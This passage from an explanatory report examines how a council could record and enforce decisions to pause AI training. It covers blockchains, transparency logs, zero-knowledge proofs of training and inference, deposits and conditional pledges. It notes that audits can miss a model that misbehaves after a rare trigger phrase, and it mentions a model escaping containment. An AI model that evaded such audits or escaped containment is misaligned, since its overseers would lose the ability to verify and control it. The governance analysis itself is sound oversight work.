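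A dishonest operator could still keep two logs and show one to the developer and the other to inspectors. To prevent this, some newer logs use independent witnesses. Each witness stores the last root it signed and signs a new one only if the new log extends the old one. If readers accept only roots signed by five of seven witnesses, the operator needs at least three dishonest witnesses to maintain two versions.

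| Record | Who could alter an old entry | Who could hide an entry | Who could create two versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed document | Holders of five members' keys | Anyone who shows an old document and withholds a newer one | Three members who sign both |
| Log with seven witnesses | The operator and five witnesses | The operator, by refusing to add it | The operator and three witnesses |
| Closed blockchain run by the council | Five members | Three members, by blocking all new entries | Three members |
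| Public blockchain | Whoever controls most of the computing power or stake | The same group, by leaving it out | Users who adopt different software |

The closed blockchain is this secure only if the members run it themselves. Yaga and colleagues point out that the administrators of such a network may be able to rewrite its history or exclude users, depending on how they set it up. If all seven members hired the same cloud company, that company could do the same. Once few computers maintain a public blockchain, an attacker can overpower them and replace old blocks, so a council that wanted its record to last for decades should keep copies elsewhere.

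Someone also has to read the record. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate issuer, created twelve certificates without permission for an internet address belonging to the network company Cloudflare. Some appeared in public logs, but Cloudflare learned of them only in September 2025. The council should pay somebody to compare its record with what the developer is doing.

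### Applying a published test

The US Department of Homeland Security developed six questions to decide whether a project needs a blockchain, and a "no" to any of them points to a simpler tool. Anil John presented the questions in *Beyond Blockchain Basics* after more than three years of research and trials at the department.

| Question | If not, consider | The council's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Do you need a distributed historical record? | Email or a spreadsheet | Yes, since every member wants its own copy |
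| Will several organisations add data? | A database | Yes |
| Is it acceptable that nobody can change or delete entries? | A database | Yes, if later entries can correct earlier ones |
| Can all users see all the data forever? | An encrypted database | Only for votes, hashes and public reasons |
| Do the parties disagree over who controls the record? | A managed database | Yes, because some are rivals |
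| Do you want a tamper-proof log of every addition? | A database | Yes |

The council passes the test if it keeps the evaluation reports out of the record. But passing means only that the council "may" have a use for a blockchain, and the test's alternatives do not include transparency logs.

*Blockchain Technology and Its Potential Use Cases* (2019) proposes a shorter test, which recommends a blockchain if a system needs both shared governance and shared operation. The council needs shared governance. It needs shared operation only if its members can't agree on who should run the log. They probably can't, because whoever ran it could delay an unwelcome entry, such as an order to stop.

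The seven-computer record recommended earlier already provides shared operation. It is a small, closed blockchain in the broad sense, and the council doesn't need tokens or a public network. The council could add a transparency log for outsiders by sending the root of its record each day to witnesses such as courts and universities. If three members later presented a different history, the witnesses could detect the change by checking it against the roots they had saved.

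At a meeting of a US government advisory board on information security, John said that 80% to 90% of the uses people were considering for a blockchain didn't need one, according to GCN (2018). He also saw "a lot of magical thinking" about how to distribute, revoke and replace keys. The council is more likely to have trouble with keys than with its choice of record.

### Secrets and mistakes that cannot be withdrawn

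John also advises never writing long-term secrets to a blockchain, even in encrypted form, because encryption eventually fails. The evaluation report might describe exactly how the model escaped containment, so the council should record only a commitment to the report, made from its text and a long random number, and store the report separately.

If the details later prove too dangerous to keep, the members can delete the report and the random number. The remaining commitment reveals nothing about the report's contents. But deleting them would also destroy evidence, which a developer facing a lawsuit might welcome. Deletion should therefore require five approvals, and the members should first sign a summary that is safe to keep.

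Ordinary mistakes also stay in the record. Yaga and colleagues explain that a later entry can correct an earlier one but can't remove it. If the council published a whistleblower's name by accident, the name would still be readable after a correction. The council could hold each entry for a day before sending it to anyone outside, so that any member could object to a name or a technical detail. An order to stop would still take effect immediately, and only its publication would be delayed.

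### The enforcement gap

A DAO's vote can directly change the program that holds its money. Allen and colleagues point out that a vote has no such direct control over AI models that run elsewhere, which they call an enforcement gap. A smart contract can record a decision to keep a run paused, but it has no connection to the developer's data centre, so the developer could restart the run and the record would remain intact.

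A smart contract can only act on what it controls, such as a deposit. To penalize a developer through that deposit, it needs evidence of what the developer did. Allen and colleagues conclude that "without mature verifiable training, governance decisions lack teeth."

### Proofs of training

A proof of training would show that a developer produced a model by following a stated procedure on committed data. It could do this without revealing the model or the data, but generating the proof is extremely slow. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system called Kaizen that needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image-recognition network that is tiny by current standards. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps would take almost three years.

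They suggest proving how well the finished model performs instead. In the council's case, the audit would work like this:

1. The safety institute chooses a measure, such as how likely the model is to refuse dangerous requests, and the range of scores that counts as a pass.
2. The developer commits to the model's weights.
3. Only then does the institute choose the test prompts, so the developer can't adjust the model to them.
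4. The developer runs the model on the prompts and proves in zero knowledge that the committed weights produced the reported score.

The computation required no longer depends on how long the training took. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the main operations took 131 seconds, and checking took less than half a second. These figures come from benchmarks of separate operations, not a complete audit, and the largest current models are much bigger. The method also uses a copy of the model with rounded weights, which may behave slightly differently from the original.

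Even a complete audit would establish only the score on the chosen prompts. A model that misbehaves after a rare phrase could pass if the institute never used that phrase. The developer could also run a different model after the audit.

Proofs of training have a more basic limitation when the council refuses permission, because the developer then has to show that it did not continue the run. A proof that one calculation took place cannot rule out others. Verifying a pause therefore requires an account of all the developer's large computers, through inspectors or the chip controls described earlier.

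### Proofs of inference

Inference means running a trained model to produce an answer. A proof of inference could show that an answer came from the approved model, which would catch a developer that secretly substituted another. According to *DiFR* (2025), the zkLLM system needed 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. A language model makes one pass for each token, a word or part of a word, so an answer of 2,000 tokens would take more than 18 days to prove.

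Newer methods reduce the delay. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of a model separately, so many machines can work at once, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) takes milliseconds where zkLLM took 388 seconds on a model with 7 billion parameters. Its proofs are about nine times as large as zkLLM's, and they rely on an assumption about neural networks called separability instead of the usual cryptographic assumptions.

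The council could check a random sample of answers. The developer would commit to all its answers each day, and the council would then choose 60 at random and demand proofs. If another model had produced 5% of the answers, the chance of catching it would be 1 − 0.95<sup>60</sup>, or about 95%. This would work for a model that the public uses, but a developer could leave secret internal use out of the answers it commits to.

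### Trusted hardware and disputes

Trusted execution environments, the sealed parts of chips that Dark DAOs rely on, can also sign a statement of what they ran. Allen and colleagues describe this as a highly efficient way to check AI calculations, because the chip runs at close to normal speed and anyone can verify the signature. But the council would have to trust the chip's maker and, to some extent, its owner. In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract signing keys from protected environments on Intel and AMD chips. The attack required physical access to the computer, and a developer has that access throughout its own data centre.

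Another approach accepts a result unless somebody disputes it. Both sides put down a deposit, and each commits to the full sequence of steps in its own version of the calculation. The smart contract compares their results at the halfway point. If the results match, the disagreement is in the second half; otherwise, it is in the first. Repeating the comparison within that half, and then within smaller sections, isolates one disputed step, which the contract can check itself. A calculation with a trillion steps needs only about 40 rounds.

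Blockchain companies already use this method for simple programs, but it is harder to apply to AI calculations. Two computers with different chips may round numbers differently and get slightly different results, even when both run the calculation correctly. Allen and colleagues describe a system called TAO, which accepts differences within measured limits. A challenger also needs the inputs to repeat the calculation, but the council's developer wants to keep its weights and training data secret.

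### How large a deposit would have to be

Allen and colleagues suggest that developers could put down a stake and lose it if they failed to prove that they had followed a decision. This would make silence costly, but the amounts are large. Suppose that secretly breaking the pause is worth $1 billion to the developer, and that the council detects a breach half the time. If the developer keeps the gain even when caught, it loses 0.5 × *D* on average from a deposit of *D*. That exceeds $1 billion only if

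*D* > $1 billion / 0.5 = $2 billion.

If detection also stopped the run before the developer gained anything, a deposit of just over $1 billion would be enough. Without that early stop, a detection rate of only 10% would raise the required deposit to $10 billion. Better inspection therefore deters violations as much as a larger deposit does, and it costs honest developers less. A $2 billion deposit that could otherwise earn 5% costs a developer $100 million a year, and a 1% annual risk of losing it to a mistaken verdict adds an expected $20 million.

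Somebody also has to decide whether a breach took place. If the council decides by vote, the rival developer should not vote, because it gains from a guilty verdict. Once there has been enough time for an appeal, the money should go to a fund that no member controls.

A smart contract could hold the deposit without a bank, but the deposit might not be entirely beyond government control. If the deposit is in Ethereum's own currency, its value could halve during the pause. Tokens backed by dollars are steadier, but the companies that issue the main ones can freeze them and must obey the courts of their own countries. An ordinary performance bond, in which a bank or insurer promises to pay if the developer breaks its agreement, would serve the same purpose wherever courts are reliable.

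A deposit has the least effect when a developer would gain the most by ignoring the decision. A developer that expected a decisive lead over every competitor might consider $2 billion a reasonable price.

### "We will pause if the others do"

Developers may be more willing to pause if their rivals do too. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development within nine hours on 12 September 2026. The proposals still depended on cooperation among the companies and some government regulation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

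A conditional pledge states how many others must join. Suppose five developers make these pledges:

| Developer | Will pause if at least this many others do |
|---|---|
| A | 1 |
| B | 2 |
| C | 3 |
| D | 3 |
| E | 5 |

We can find the largest possible pause by starting with all five and removing anyone whose condition isn't met. E drops out because there are only four others. A, B, C and D each still have enough partners, so these four pause. But if D later withdraws, C has only two partners and leaves, followed by B and then A, which ends the pause.

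Without a procedure, all four might wait for another to go first. A smart contract could collect the pledges as hidden commitments, reveal them together and find the largest group. It could then lock in every member's deposit at the same moment, so nobody would be exposed alone. A law firm or government agency could do this too, so the contract is an advantage only if the developers trust no such intermediary.

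Verification is still the main obstacle, because no contract can detect whether C has stopped. In September, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators offices, badges and company laptops, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Such evaluators could report a breach to the contract. A developer could still hide work from them, but it probably couldn't hide a very large training run for long.

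Antitrust law could prevent the agreement. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that American law may treat a joint slowdown as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or innovation. Existing exemptions, such as the one for joint research, give only partial protection. A lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally coordinating a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The accusation is unproven, but a contract that made each company's pause depend on its rivals' would give such plaintiffs clearer evidence of an agreement than public statements do. Altman said OpenAI didn't need an exemption before working on safety, but that position is easier to defend for a company that slows down alone than for one whose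 promise depends on its competitors. Companies would be at less legal risk if a law ordered or expressly permitted the pause.

Developers may also want to change the terms. If a reliable repair becomes available after two weeks, they shouldn't have to stay paused for six months because a program can't be altered. But if the participants can change the contract whenever they all agree, they can also release one another's deposits once the pause becomes expensive. The public would bear the risk and have no say. The contract should therefore require someone outside the group, such as the safety institute, to approve ending the pause early.

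### Who is liable for a vote

A vote on a blockchain legally binds a developer only if a law, the developer's licence or a contract it has signed gives the vote that effect. American and European courts generally can't reject a signature merely because it is electronic, so the council's record could serve as evidence.

The voters may also be legally liable. A group that acts together without registering as a company can become a general partnership, in which each partner may have to pay all of the group's debts. In November 2024, a federal judge in California let a lawsuit proceed against three investment firms as alleged partners in Lido, one of the DAOs discussed earlier. In another California case, the court ordered Ooki DAO, which ran a trading platform, to pay a penalty of more than $640,000 in 2023 after nobody appeared to defend it.

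The claim that a program runs itself is also a weak defence. Allen and colleagues explain that the prosecutions of two Tornado Cash developers depended on whether they had operated a service, not on whether they had written the code. Allen and colleagues expect unclear liability to discourage people from governing AI systems collectively.

If the council approved a run that caused a disaster, victims could argue that all seven members were partners. The civil-society body might go bankrupt while the states claimed immunity. The council should therefore register as a legal entity or operate under a treaty, with insurance and a clear rule on who compensates victims. Wyoming's decentralised unincorporated nonprofit association, a legal form designed for DAOs, would not fit because it needs at least 100 members.

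### When law and contract are enough

If the developer and the council are in one country, the ordinary legal system solves most of the enforcement problem. A regulator can make the developer's licence depend on the council's permission, a court can order the developer to stop the run, and officials can enter the building. Judges can also handle cases that a program's author did not foresee. If the developer copied the paused model, renamed it and continued training, a judge could call that a breach, while a smart contract might treat the copy as an unrelated model. Signed documents and a log would be a sufficient record. A judge could enforce little in a voluntary text such as the White House Accord.

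The argument is weaker when the three states on the council disagree. State A's court can't send inspectors into State B, and neither state is likely to accept the other's database as final. A shared record at least prevents State B from denying that it approved a condition or claiming that it received a different version. Deposits and keys that no single state controls could also be used to penalize a state without a common court. But if State B ordered its developer to restart the run, the other states could take only what State B had already put outside its own control.

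The council could reduce this problem by having each state pass the same law before the first vote, barring developers on its territory from resuming a paused run unless the shared record contains a valid permission. Each developer would then answer to the courts of the state where it operates. If a state ignored its own law, the others could suspend their obligations or cut off its chip supply, as states have long done when a partner breaks a treaty. The record would show which decision the state had broken.
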